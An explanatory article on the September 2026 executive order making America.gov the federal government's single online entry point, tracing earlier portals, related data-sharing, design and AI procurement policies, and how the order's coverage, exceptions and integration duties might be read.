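# The executive order requiring federal agencies to integrate their services with America.gov

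## Single government websites before 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov", on 29 September 2026, at the website's launch. The order makes America.gov "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). Covered services are, roughly, the ones that many people use. Agencies must connect many of their services to the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026).

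The order describes America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). By then federal officials had been using the front-door metaphor for at least eleven years, and the government had been running a single general website for twenty-six. Those earlier efforts generally did not handle transactions. For example, the general site explained how to renew a passport, but people had to go to another site or office to renew it.

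### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action on policy or management, according to Ballotpedia's *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, an article on another of Trump's orders. Each order has a number, cites its legal authority and appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

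A president can use an executive order to direct the Secretary of State to put passport renewal online, so far as existing statutes allow, but only Congress can amend those statutes or appropriate money. A later president can revoke an executive order by issuing a new one.

Executive orders usually set out these limits in their closing sections, as did the one President Joe Biden signed on the same subject in December 2021. The White House's *Executive Order on Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery* (2021) told agencies to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". It did not change the authority that agencies and their heads already had by law, and it created no right that a member of the public could enforce against the government in court. Independent agencies, which Congress has placed at some distance from the president, were only "strongly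 encouraged" to comply.

Two offices carry out orders of this kind. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, prepares the president's budget and issues memoranda that agencies must follow. One such memorandum, Vought (2026), *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, was issued by OMB's director and makes Login.gov, a shared account, the standard way to sign in to federal websites. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government and runs technology that agencies share, including Login.gov. It has also run the government's general website from the beginning.

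### FirstGov and USA.gov

The government was already working on that website, a government-wide portal, when the internet entrepreneur Eric Brewer offered in 1999 to donate a powerful search engine. His offer sped up the work, and the site opened in 2000 as FirstGov.gov. This account comes from USAGov, the GSA programme that runs the site today. The programme goes back to telephone information centres in the 1960s and to a centre in Pueblo, Colorado, that sent out government booklets from the early 1970s. A Spanish-language version of FirstGov followed in October 2003, and in January 2007 GSA gave the main site its present name, USA.gov.

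GSA and 22 other agencies jointly funded the site in 2001 and 2002, and Congress has funded it through annual appropriations since 2002. Section 204 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal internet portal, and USAGov cites it as the legal mandate for USA.gov. An executive order cannot repeal this statutory requirement, so any decision about USA.gov's future now that America.gov exists has to take it into account.

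A search engine helps people find pages but leaves forms and accounts on the agencies' own sites. USA.gov kept to this pattern as it grew. In October 2015 the programme's staff wrote in USAGov's *Opening the Federal Front Door* (2015) that over the past year it had "reinvented itself as the federal front door". They listed a new publishing system, better websites, live agents to answer questions and printed guides to avoiding fraud, all of which help people find and understand information. Two months later, USAGov's *Learning How to Build a Better "Front Door" for the Federal Government* (2015) described months of conversations around the country about what people liked and hated in their dealings with the federal government. The programme held these conversations with 18F, a digital design and engineering team inside GSA.

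*Public Experience Portfolio*, GSA's undated profile of the office that runs USAGov, reports that the programme connects people to government information more than 113 million times a year. That total includes both language versions of the website, social media, email, and calls and chats to the contact centre, so it is not a count of visits to USA.gov.

### A law about agencies' own websites

In 2018, Congress passed the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act (21st Century IDEA), a bipartisan law that Trump signed in his first term (Government Executive, 2025). It set requirements for agencies' own websites. New and redesigned sites had to meet common standards based on the U.S. Web Design System, a set of page components and style rules meant to make federal sites accessible and usable on phones. Biden's 2021 order restated agencies' duties under the Act, including modernising their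 websites, digitising paper services and forms, and speeding up the use of electronic signatures.

Agencies complied unevenly. Four years later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reported in *To Successfully Rebuild USA.gov, GSA Needs to Better Understand the Customer Journey* (2022) that there were around 5,700 federal websites and that many agencies had still not adopted the design system for their existing sites. ITIF had reviewed 4,500 sites in 2017 and judged most of them bad, and in 2022 it thought little had changed. As an example, it described a visitor who leaves the carefully designed COVID.gov and lands a few minutes later on the Social Security Administration's cluttered site.

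Even with perfect compliance, the government would have had several thousand good websites that looked alike. That consistency would have been useful and made switching between agencies less jarring, but visitors would still have had to go from one site to another.

### The 2021 customer-experience order

Biden's Executive Order 14058 was the most ambitious of these efforts before 2025. According to its opening section, agency paperwork takes up more than 9 billion hours of the public's time each year, a burden the order calls a "time tax". *Putting the Public First* (2021), the White House fact sheet released with the order, described "a tangled web of Government websites, offices, and phone numbers". Earlier presidential orders on customer service, issued in 1993 and 2011, mostly asked agencies to set standards and write plans, while the 2021 order named particular services and the officials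 who had to fix them.

The State Department was to let people renew a passport online without mailing documents. The Social Security Administration was to build a way for people to upload forms and evidence from a phone, and Homeland Security was to create a streamlined online application for disaster aid. The Department of Education was to add a loan repayment portal to StudentAid.gov. Veterans Affairs was to bring its digital services together on VA.gov and its mobile app. Seventeen departments and agencies also had to report to OMB on what they needed to improve in how they designed and managed services.

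The order also set up a standing system for what it called high-impact service providers. These are federal bodies, chosen by OMB's director, whose services greatly affect the public "because of a large customer base or a critical effect on those served". The definition includes services that states administer with federal money. ITIF counted 35 such providers in 2022. Each year, every provider had to choose a few services to prioritize for improvement, guided by research into the moments that matter most to the people who use them. The test for designating providers was looser than the one in the 2026 order, which selects services mainly by their number of users, because OMB could designate a provider with few customers if those customers depended on it.

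Two years on, the administration published its own account of the order's 36 commitments to improve services, under the title *Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery to Rebuild Trust in Government*. Passport renewal shows how uneven the progress was. More than 500,000 people applied through a limited online pilot. The State Department then paused the pilot in March 2023 to make changes that customers had asked for, and as of December it expected to launch the service at the end of that year. For scale, the department issued 24 million passports in 2023. Other commitments had moved further:

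| Department | What the order asked for | Position in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Easier online tax payment and scheduled call-backs | Call-backs open to up to 95% of taxpayers seeking live help; online replies to 10 of the most common tax notices |
| Agriculture | A simpler application for direct farm loans | Form down from 29 pages to 13 and in use about 18,400 times; online version open |
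| Interior | Electronic permits for wildlife and plants | Five export permit applications online since June 2023 |
| Labor | An end to compulsory paper documents in workers' compensation | New claims and benefit forms possible through an expanded online portal; no later news on a separate telehealth commitment since December 2022 |

The administration reported these figures about its own work, and some of the benefits are estimates, such as the halving of the time a farmer needs to fill in the loan form. The changes themselves are fairly concrete, and each was made to an agency's own system. The farmer applies to the Farm Service Agency, the exporter goes to the Fish and Wildlife Service's permits page, and the taxpayer answers the notice through the IRS.

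### Why the transactions stayed with the agencies

The 2021 order required GSA to draw up a roadmap for redesigning USA.gov as a "Federal Front Door" from which people could "navigate to" every federal benefit, service and programme, with content from Benefits.gov, Grants.gov and other sites folded in. Dave Zvenyach, who then led GSA's technology arm, wanted people to be able to finish the whole task on USA.gov. *How GSA is Remaking USA.gov* (Government Executive, 2022) reports that at a webinar in April 2022 Zvenyach said "people go to USA.gov and then we refer people", and proposed "service completion" instead. GSA asked for $15 million in new money for the 2023 fiscal year to start the work.

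GSA later unveiled a redesigned site that was a better guide. MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Newly Redesigned USA.gov Websites* reported that months of testing had gone into making government information easier and quicker to reach. GSA's profile of the programme lists two services for priority improvement, finding information and "Determining eligibility and referrals". In the second, a visitor who has lost a relative, is retiring or has a disability answers questions, gets a filtered list of benefits that may apply, and goes on to the responsible agency.

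Part of the reason is that a site has to do much more to take applications than to provide correct links. To accept a claim for benefits, it has to apply the programme's eligibility rules, check what the person enters against the agency's records, and pass the result back securely. ITIF estimated that a USA.gov that took applications would have to exchange data with dozens of sources. In April 2022, GSA was still working through the privacy and policy questions this raised.

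Signing in was another obstacle, because without a common account, people using a shared site would have to log in separately for each benefit. According to Vought's memorandum of August 2026, agencies still used different identity systems, so people kept several sign-ons and agencies paid to check identities that had already been verified elsewhere. The 2021 order had partly addressed this by directing the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA to make Login.gov accounts work across the department's sites.

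ITIF attributed these problems to the independence of agencies, which manage budgets of many billions of dollars and run their programmes largely on their own. It argued that customers see one government and expect from it what they get from a bank, where a single website handles nearly everything, and said Britain had come closer to this with GOV.UK. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. The 2021 order did not require agencies to bring their transactions to USA.gov, so the transactions would have stayed where they were even if the data and the sign-in had been ready. Much of the order instead strengthened agencies' own sites as destinations, with measures such as a repayment portal on StudentAid.gov and a unified VA.gov. The wording was sometimes weak even for tasks that involved several agencies. For example, OMB, GSA and the Postal Service were only "encouraged to collaborate"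 on letting people change their address once for the whole government.

GSA therefore had to find agencies willing to volunteer. To attract them, it said in its budget request that USAGov might eventually take over security for their public-facing pages, leaving agencies to protect the systems behind them. Zvenyach spoke of significant benefits "if we find a good partner to work with". The 2026 order instead instructs agencies to connect, but when the new site opened, agencies still provided the services themselves. FedScoop reported that on launch day America.gov answered questions and directed people to the places where services were. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said people would be able to complete tasks on the site itself in 2027.

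## Federal design, data-sharing and AI policy from January 2025 to September 2026

When GSA proposed in 2022 to let people complete government transactions on USA.gov, it could not readily access other agencies' data or require those agencies to take part. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration loosened the rules on data-sharing and gave the White House a leading role in designing government websites. It also closed 18F, the GSA team that had worked on the earlier front door project.

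### Staff cuts in early 2025

The cuts began at the U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit of technologists that Trump turned into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting drive associated with Elon Musk. Kate Green, a former engineer in the unit, estimated that it laid off about 20 designers on 14 February 2025, according to Government Executive's *Trump signs order calling for improved government design* (2025). Another person familiar with the layoffs said that product managers, designers and researchers were laid off first, and that people who were not engineers were not valued much.

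In March GSA shut down 18F, eleven years after founding it. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that GSA had judged the team "non-essential". 18F had built prototypes and web applications with agencies, and in mid-2023 it had more than 30 designers. It had also created the U.S. Web Design System with the U.S. Digital Service, which now has a different purpose. GSA still maintains the design system.

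### The information-silos order

Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, on 20 March 2025. Silos are records that one agency keeps apart from the rest. The order requires agency heads to give federal officials designated by the president or agency heads (or their designees) "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data, software and computer systems. The access must serve the administration's priorities in finding and eliminating waste, fraud and abuse, and it includes sharing and merging records between agencies.

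The order also requires agency heads to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even when a contractor or other third party holds the database. It gives the Secretary of Labor the same access to all unemployment data and related payment records.

Agencies had 30 days to withdraw or change any internal guidance that hindered data sharing. In the same period they had to send OMB a list of the regulations that govern access to unclassified data and recommend which to drop or amend. The list had to include system of records notices, in which an agency tells the public what personal records it keeps and who may receive them. This was probably the most consequential of the paperwork requirements, because an agency can lawfully widen some of its sharing by rewriting a notice, even though a president cannot repeal the Privacy Act of 1974 by executive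 order and most of the order's commands apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law".

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the fact sheet released with the order, presented shared data as a way to stop waste and fraud. The order also aims to reduce bureaucratic duplication. A benefits office that cannot see another agency's records may well pay someone who no longer qualifies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, rejected the administration's explanation, arguing that the order goes against good practice in data security and serves the administration's deportation goals at the expense of privacy.

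The order does not mention immigration, so POGO's charge about deportation concerns how officials would use the data. The text gives more support to the critics' security concerns. Its only condition is a fraud-related purpose, and it does not limit how many officials may qualify or require an outside check on whether a request meets that condition.

An online clearinghouse of lawsuits links Trump's order (2025) to a case that California brought against the Department of Health and Human Services and to another by the group American Oversight. On 16 December 2025 Representative Erin Houchin introduced a bill, *H.R. 6749* (2025), to write the order into statute, and it went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

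The March 2025 order is less useful for a website like America.gov than its breadth suggests. It lets officials look into other agencies' records to catch improper payments, but it does not direct agencies to build anything that would let one agency confirm information another already holds, so that people applying for benefits online need not enter it again.

### AI models for agencies

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Much of the plan concerns industry, energy and foreign policy, but one part covers the government's own use of AI. It recommended that agencies give every employee whose work could benefit access to a leading language model and training in using it. It also recommended that GSA manage a purchasing "toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several models while complying with privacy and transparency law. Finally, it proposed that OMB convene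 the agencies that have high-impact service providers, a category defined in Biden's 2021 order, to test AI in services to the public. This last recommendation comes closest to what America.gov later did. The plan set no dates for agencies to carry out its recommendations.

GSA soon launched USAi, a platform on which agencies can test and adopt generative AI at no cost to themselves, which it presented as a way to carry out the plan. In Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*, GSA deputy administrator Stephen Ehikian called USAi an "on ramp" and compared it to the agency's earlier work moving agencies to cloud computing. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, expected it to lower costs and improve public services.

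GSA also negotiated very low prices with the models' makers. Google announced "Gemini for Government" on 21 August 2025, the day Trump signed his order on federal design. FedScoop's *Trump targets federal web design in new executive order* appeared in a bulletin that covered both. The package cost each agency 47 cents for one year and included Google's Gemini models, the research and note-taking tool NotebookLM, and AI agents for research and generating ideas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were starting to offer government versions of their products, but Google had the advantage of a large existing business selling cloud services to federal agencies.

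Google's price of 47 cents for a whole agency is an introductory offer and does not indicate what the service costs to run. GSA announced that the offer would stand through 2026. An agency that signed up immediately reached the end of its year at that price in August 2026, and as of early December the offer itself has only weeks left. What agencies will pay afterwards matters more now than it did in 2025, because an agency can cut back on staff software more easily than it can withdraw a service that the public has come to rely on.

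These purchases were mainly for the government's own workforce. OMB has separate rules on how agencies may use AI. Before America.gov, the administration had tried a public chatbot on a small scale. Its nutrition website, RealFood.gov, used xAI's chatbot Grok and at first named the product. The White House removed the name after a reporter asked about it, according to Government Executive's *New White House design team aims for ‘delightful’ websites* (2026).

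### America by Design

The team behind RealFood.gov also built America.gov. The team grew out of a project at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, which kept federal workers' paper retirement files 230 feet underground in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Nearly 100,000 retirement applications a year went there by post. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, joined DOGE in early 2025, expecting to stay six months, and worked on an online replacement. The agency has since opened an online application after trying to do so for years.

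Other agency heads then asked Gebbia for help with their websites. In Arena Magazine's *Designing America*, an admiring profile, Gebbia describes pitching a national design programme at least twenty times around Washington before presenting it to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and then to Trump. He modelled it on a programme that President Richard Nixon began in 1972 to tidy up the government's visual identity, and obtained six hundred pages of that programme's records from the National Archives.

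Trump signed Executive Order 14338 on 21 August 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) establishes an initiative called "America by Design" and a National Design Studio inside the White House, with a Chief Design Officer, the post that Gebbia took. An administrator who reports to the chief of staff's office leads the studio. The studio has no end date, but the order also sets up a temporary organisation within it that can take on volunteers, as DOGE could, and that ends after three years, in August 2028.

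Agencies had to consult the Chief Design Officer and "produce initial results by July 4, 2026", the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. They were to start with the websites and physical offices that matter most in daily life. GSA was to update the U.S. Web Design System, and the Chief Design Officer was to help agencies comply with the 2018 law on federal websites. These powers are modest on paper, since the studio "will advise agencies" and the order did not require agency heads to follow Gebbia's advice.

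To show why the order was needed, the White House released statistics in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Improves our Nation Through Better Design*:

- The government had an estimated 26,000 websites.
- Only 6% rated "good" for mobile performance.
- Some 45% were not mobile friendly.
- Fewer than 20% used code from the U.S. Web Design System.

The fact sheet gives no source or method for these figures, and they are hard to compare with others. ITIF counted around 5,700 federal websites in 2022. The gap may be due to different definitions, since Gebbia has spoken of 27,000 websites but only 7,000 to 8,000 .gov domains, and one domain can hold many sites. The last figure is lower than the 30% that Government Executive reported for use of the standards in mid-2023, but the two may not be comparable, because a site can follow the standards without using the shared code. FedScoop noted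 that the Biden administration, in its final days, had reported that scores for more than half of federal websites had improved over the previous year. Nobody seriously disputed that many federal sites are old and work badly on phones. But the 2018 law already required agencies to fix them, and the new order did not explain why agencies would now comply.

#### Results by the July 2026 deadline

The order does not define "initial results" or require agencies to publish any. The best evidence of what the initiative achieved is therefore the studio's output, which was mostly new websites for the president's programmes. By February 2026 the studio had launched just over ten. One advertised the Trump Gold Card, a route to permanent residency for a $1 million payment. Among the others, TrumpRx lists discounted cash prices for prescription drugs, Genesis promotes an AI research initiative at the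 Department of Energy, and RealFood.gov presents the new dietary guidelines.

The site for Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, was closer to an ordinary public service. The National Design Studio designed the sign-up process and worked with the brokerage Robinhood on the part where families manage their money. The studio, which had a mandate to advise agencies, also operates the programme's public website for the Treasury Department, according to the department's *Accessibility Policy* for the site.

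There has been much less progress on the order's larger aim of improving agencies' existing sites. A former 18F employee doubted from the start that this was possible, telling NOTUS that one design officer could not work with every agency within a year. At the time, the studio employed no more than a handful of people. As of February, the update to the Web Design System was still a plan, and one of the studio's engineers wrote publicly about building a standard to succeed the system.

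By June 2026 the studio appeared to be moving into older and more sensitive services. beSpacific's *Redesign of US government websites stokes surveillance fears*, an extract from a Guardian investigation, reported that the studio was apparently developing or redeveloping sites for passports and voter registration as well as drug prices and children's savings. Critics told the newspaper that the studio's methods seemed to break federal law. In Arena's profile, Gebbia said that replacing a Social Security card online took at least 87 clicks, and that an unpublished prototype needed twelve. A prototype does not have to handle the agency's real records, so twelve is better read as a target.

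#### The dispute over the studio

Gebbia calls better websites "the least controversial thing you could be working on". In *America's first chief design officer Joe Gebbia*, an interview with the architecture and design magazine Dezeen, he argued that a presidential initiative has the political "air cover" such work needs. This is a reasonable point about the earlier efforts, which had depended on agencies' goodwill. Matt Lira, who worked on innovation in Trump's first White House, similarly said the studio could finally carry out policies that had been waiting for years. He also praised Gebbia for treating career officials and vendors with respect during the retirement project.

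Former federal designers replied that the administration had first got rid of the people who were doing this work. The studio's timeline of government design stops in the 1970s, and Ashleigh Axios, a creative director in the Obama White House, responded to it by comparing the studio to someone who burns a landscape and then stands alone in the middle of it. We the Builders, a site Green publishes, described America by Design as a real opportunity but said the studio would have to "wade through mountains of rubble" left by DOGE. Lira replied that the layoffs were not Gebbia's decision and hoped the new team would be "a net balance positive" against the loss.

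The government lost about 50 designers at 18F and the U.S. Digital Service, if 18F had as many designers when it closed as in 2023. By its first anniversary, the studio had grown to a few dozen staff, including engineers. So it had perhaps replaced the lost headcount, but after a gap of a year or more and largely with people new to government.

A design team's experience affects the accessibility of its sites, meaning how usable they are for people with disabilities. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their sites accessible. Chris Hinds of Equalize Digital, a consultancy that has worked for NASA, reviewed three of the studio's early sites for NOTUS. Hinds found low-contrast text and pages without the heading structure that screen reader users need to navigate, and concluded that none of the three came close to the standard. Ethan Marcotte, formerly of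 18F, pointed out that several of the studio's sites made visitors download several megabytes to see a single page, a burden for anyone with an old phone or a limited data plan. The studio's founding fact sheet had listed poor mobile performance as a problem.

An administration official said that the studio follows standard accessibility processes and fixes faults very quickly. Some evidence supports this. When a designer listed problems with TrumpRx on X in February 2026, Edward Coristine, who leads the studio's engineers and came from DOGE, posted fixes the same day. By then, automated tests found hardly any errors on some of the studio's sites, though others still had them. Fixing faults after launch is tolerable on a site that advertises drug prices but would be riskier on one where people apply for disability benefits.

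### The September 2026 order on veterans' records

Three weeks before the America.gov launch, Trump signed an order that applied data-sharing to a single group, service members and veterans. The White House's *Accelerating Access to Veterans’ Benefits and Employment Opportunities*, dated 8 September 2026, requires the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to share its records on service members with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). VA needs these personnel files, health records and in-service treatment notes to decide whether a veteran qualifies for care or compensation.

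| Deadline | What the departments must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days (8 October 2026) | Send VA the full records of each service member at the moment of discharge |
| 120 days (6 January 2027) | Review and modify technology contracts so that the two departments' systems can exchange records |
| 180 days (7 March 2027) | Share records continuously from the day a person enlists; release AI tools that simplify applications for benefits |

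Transferring records had been taking 90 to 180 days because of old computer systems, according to Government Executive's *Trump signs veterans benefits order calling for improved data sharing* (2026). VA expected faster sharing to cut 20 to 30 days from the average disability claim, and reported that the average had already fallen from 141.5 days to 76.1 under the current administration. If both figures hold, a typical claim would take about seven or eight weeks. As of early December 2026, only the first of the three deadlines has passed.

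The AI tools must bring applications together in "a comprehensive single source" that includes job training and openings from the Department of Labor. VA already uses AI and automation to process claims. Democrats worry that this is causing more errors. VA officials deny it and say human reviewers make the final decisions. The order does not mention America.gov or specify which website should house the single source, so it left open whether veterans would get a separate website.

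The order sets much tighter limits on data-sharing than the order of March 2025. It names two departments and particular kinds of record, cites the Privacy Act among the laws that the sharing must respect, and is meant to serve the veteran's own application. America.gov will need many similar arrangements if it is to handle transactions, and setting the terms of this one took a presidential order.

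### What the America.gov order inherits and what it adds

Much of America.gov was in place or under way before Trump signed the order of 29 September. The studio had existed for a year. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had told reporters by February 2026 that he was working with it on a single "digital front door", so that people would not have to give the same information to several agencies. Vought had made Login.gov the common sign-in in August. Agencies had been trying out commercial AI models for a year at almost no cost. The studio had also received a similar but smaller assignment in a November 2025 order on foster care, which was to help build a platform that would assess the needs of people who had been in care and draw up a plan for each of them.

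Under America by Design, an agency had to consult Gebbia but could then improve its own website in its own way. The September order instead requires agencies to integrate many of their services with a single site, America.gov, Robles reported. The purpose of linking agencies also shifts, from mainly catching improper payments in March 2025 to helping applicants.

This obligation also changes the studio's work. The studio became known for new sites, which it could design without regard to older systems, but passport renewals and benefit claims depend on software and contracts that agencies have built up over decades. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, said of government websites that "once you have seen one of them, you've seen one of them". Each has its own technology and contractor, and often only one person knows the password. 18F and the Digital Service spent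 about a decade learning to work under these conditions, and the administration now needs that knowledge for many agencies at once.

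## What the order requires of agencies

Executive Order 14432 fills about four pages of the Federal Register, starting on page 63121 of volume 91. It states the purpose of America.gov, includes promises about how the site will work, and gives tasks to GSA, OMB, the National Design Studio and the agencies that serve the public.

Bureaucracy Times, a blog that covers the Federal Register, quoted some of the order's provisions and paraphrased others on the day the order appeared in the Register. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, a law firm's running list of presidential actions, summarises the order in one sentence. The two accounts agree on which services are exempt, but both paraphrase the order's scope, and the official text may be narrower or broader.

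### Who has to do what

Bureaucracy Times cites these provisions:

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose section | America.gov is a point of entry "through which an individual may sign in" |
| Section 2(c) | Unified access will not create a central federal system of records about the American people |
| Section 2(e) | Any "super intelligence" (the order's term for AI) used with the site will be accurate, reliable and transparent |
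| Section 4(b) | GSA must integrate Login.gov and use it as America.gov's authentication service, which checks that a returning account holder is the same person |
| Section 5(b)(iii) | Every agency must complete its Login.gov integration under OMB's memorandum of August 2026, numbered M-26-18 |

The promises in section 2 are statements of policy, which usually guide officials in carrying out the rest of an order and do not themselves assign tasks. Sections 4 and 5 contain instructions.

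The instruction to GSA in section 4(b) is probably the easiest to follow, because GSA already operates both America.gov and Login.gov and needs no other agency's consent to connect them. OMB must turn the four-page order into detailed directions in an implementation memo due within 90 days. Greenberg Traurig lists the National Design Studio alongside GSA and OMB among the bodies that must establish the portal, a larger role than the advisory one the studio had under the 2025 design order.

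The agencies have the hardest task, which is to connect services they built and paid for separately. They remain responsible for those services. For example, Congress gave the Secretary of State the power to issue passports, so the State Department will still decide who gets one, whichever website takes the application.

### Legal limits and money

According to Greenberg Traurig, integration must comply with the Privacy Act, OMB's Login.gov memorandum and 6 U.S.C. 1523(b)(1)(D). The last of these, part of a 2015 cybersecurity law, requires agencies to use GSA's single sign-on platform on any public website where people must authenticate themselves. Congress required GSA to develop the platform that same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Login.gov* (2023).

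This gives the sign-in part of the order a basis in statute that a later president could not revoke. The duty to connect services to America.gov looks less secure, because the E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal internet portal but does not require agencies to let people complete their business there. A future president could probably cancel the duty to connect services with a new order and leave the sign-in rule in effect.

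Even a statute does not guarantee results. The 2015 law gave agencies one year to adopt the shared sign-on, but in August 2026 OMB was still describing agencies with separate identity systems. The new order will need close follow-up from OMB to do better.

Agencies will have to pay for the work from existing funds or ask Congress for more. The administration argues that shared systems eventually save money. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Login.gov policy says that online services often cost a fraction as much as phone calls and office visits, and that wider use of Login.gov reduces spending on duplicate identity checks. Both points are plausible, but an agency has to pay its programmers and contractors at the start, and the savings come only after people change how they deal with the agency.

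### Which services are covered

The order requires agencies to connect covered services, which Bureaucracy Times paraphrases as "those with more than 100,000 annual users". The definition excludes the Department of War, the Intelligence Community, and the filing of tax returns with the IRS. Greenberg Traurig lists the same exceptions, but only Bureaucracy Times gives the 100,000 figure.

A numerical threshold is easy to state and directs the work to the services that affect the most people, but it also excludes small services that people depend on heavily. For example, the Agriculture Department's simplified application for direct farm loans had been used about 18,400 times by December 2023. At a similar rate, the loans would fall well short of the threshold, even though a farmer who needs one may have nowhere else to borrow.

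#### Counting users

The threshold is hard to apply because the result depends on what counts as a service and who counts as its user. For example, the Office of Personnel Management receives nearly 100,000 retirement applications a year. If the service is "applying to retire" and its users are the applicants, it narrowly misses the threshold. Defining the service as "federal retirement" would easily meet it, because the users would include more than two million retirees and survivors who receive payments and sometimes need to change an address or a bank account.

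An agency could therefore avoid the work by describing its programmes as many small services, or take part by grouping them together. OMB can prevent this by publishing a list of covered services or a rule for counting them.

Such a rule would have to settle some other points:

- whether people who apply by post or phone count, or only those who use a website
- which year's figures apply, since demand for something like disaster loans rises and falls with the hurricane season
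- whether businesses count as users

The last point could matter for a site such as SAM.gov, where companies register to do business with the government. The order's purpose section refers to "an individual" signing in, which suggests its drafters had members of the public in mind. But a statement of purpose does not normally narrow a definition elsewhere in the text.

#### The exceptions

The tax exception covers filing returns, not everything the IRS does. People also use the IRS website to check on refunds, pay what they owe, see past records and answer notices. Under the definition as paraphrased, these services are covered if enough people use them, and several surely have far more than 100,000 users a year. Someone might then be able to track a refund through America.gov but have to file the return elsewhere.

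The exception for the Department of War is much broader because it excludes a whole department. That department's public services include TRICARE, the health programme for service members, military retirees and their families, which covers more than nine million people. The Department of Veterans Affairs is not exempt, so a military retiree could find that VA health care is connected to America.gov but TRICARE is not.

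This exception and the one for intelligence agencies follow the 2015 law, which also exempts the Defense Department, national security systems and the Intelligence Community from its sign-on requirement. MeriTalk reports that OMB's Login.gov mandate does not apply to the Defense Department either. The intelligence exception should have little effect on the public, because intelligence agencies provide few public services. Some ordinary departments, such as the State Department, contain an intelligence office, but reading the exception to cover passports for that reason would be strained.

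#### Programmes that states run

The federal government pays for food stamps and helps pay for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, but states take the applications and decide most cases. Each programme has tens of millions of recipients. Biden's 2021 order expressly included such programmes, but published accounts of the 2026 order do not make clear whether its definition also includes them.

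The president cannot order a state to rebuild its website. The federal agencies that oversee state-run programmes could send people from America.gov to the right state's application, which would help someone who does not know where to start. Going further would require each state's agreement, or conditions on federal funding that the law already allows.

### Independent agencies and waivers

Neither account lists independent agencies among the exceptions, and Bureaucracy Times describes the Login.gov instruction as applying to every agency. The administration expects at least one independent agency to take part. At the launch, Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, presented a plan for people to verify their identity through Login.gov and pass the information to several agencies, including the Social Security Administration, which has been independent since 1995.

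It is less certain whether the order covers regulatory commissions. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, runs the National Do Not Call Registry, where far more than 100,000 people a year register a phone number to stop sales calls. Whether it must connect the registry depends on how the order defines "agency". Many executive orders borrow the definition in the Paperwork Reduction Act, which includes independent regulators, but some then add a clause excluding them. Biden's customer-experience order only encouraged independent agencies to comply. Trump has generally been stricter with them. His February 2025 order required independent regulators to submit their significant rules for White House review, so making compliance voluntary would depart from his usual approach.

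The accounts do not mention any waiver that would let an agency keep a covered service off America.gov, but agencies have some flexibility on sign-in. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) quotes OMB's memorandum as allowing other sign-in options where Login.gov cannot fully meet a need, or where removing an existing option would burden many users. The 2015 law also lets an agency head exempt a particular system by certifying to OMB, among other things, that compliance would be excessively burdensome and is not needed to keep the system secure.

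These provisions would not excuse an agency from connecting its service. For example, an agency that kept a second sign-in option for people who already have an account with a private company would still have to make the service available through America.gov. OMB could add a process for extensions in its implementation memo, and likely will because some agencies' systems are old.

### What "integrate" could mean

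Connecting a service to America.gov could mean anything from adding a link to rebuilding an application. For someone replacing a lost Social Security card, for example, the results would be very different.

If an agency integrates a service through a link, a person can ask America.gov how to replace a Social Security card, read which documents are needed, and then apply on the Social Security Administration's website. The agency has to supply little more than accurate information and a working web address. America.gov already worked roughly this way for many services on launch day.

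With a shared sign-in, the person logs in once through Login.gov and uses the same account on the Social Security website. The agency has to accept that account and match it to the right person in its records. It still handles the form and makes the decision.

In a full transaction, the person fills in the form on America.gov. The site sends the answers to the Social Security Administration, whose system checks them against its records and either accepts the request or requires more evidence. America.gov then shows the result. The two systems need an agreed data format, a secure connection, and a way to recover if one of them fails halfway through. The agency may also have to revise its public notices about who receives personal records. If the questions on the form change, the agency may need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

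The order clearly requires agencies to use the shared sign-in. The duty to integrate probably also means more than adding a link, which agencies could have done without an order. It is less clear whether agencies must let people complete full transactions on America.gov. Gebbia said at a launch that people will be able to complete tasks there in 2027, which shows what the administration intends but does not bind agencies. The phrase "single point of entry" does not settle the question either, because a person can enter at America.gov and finish on another site.

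OMB's memo could reasonably set different levels of integration for different services. Letting people complete a full transaction on America.gov is worth the expense for something simple that millions of people do, such as changing an address. It makes less sense for a disability claim, which can involve months of medical evidence and correspondence. For such a claim, America.gov may only be able to usefully add a good sign-in and a clear view of the claim's progress.

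#### The separate duty to use Login.gov

Agencies must connect covered services to America.gov and use Login.gov on their own websites. OMB had already required them to use Login.gov before Trump signed the order. An agency can adopt Login.gov without starting to connect its services to America.gov, because people can use a Login.gov account on the agency's own site without visiting America.gov.

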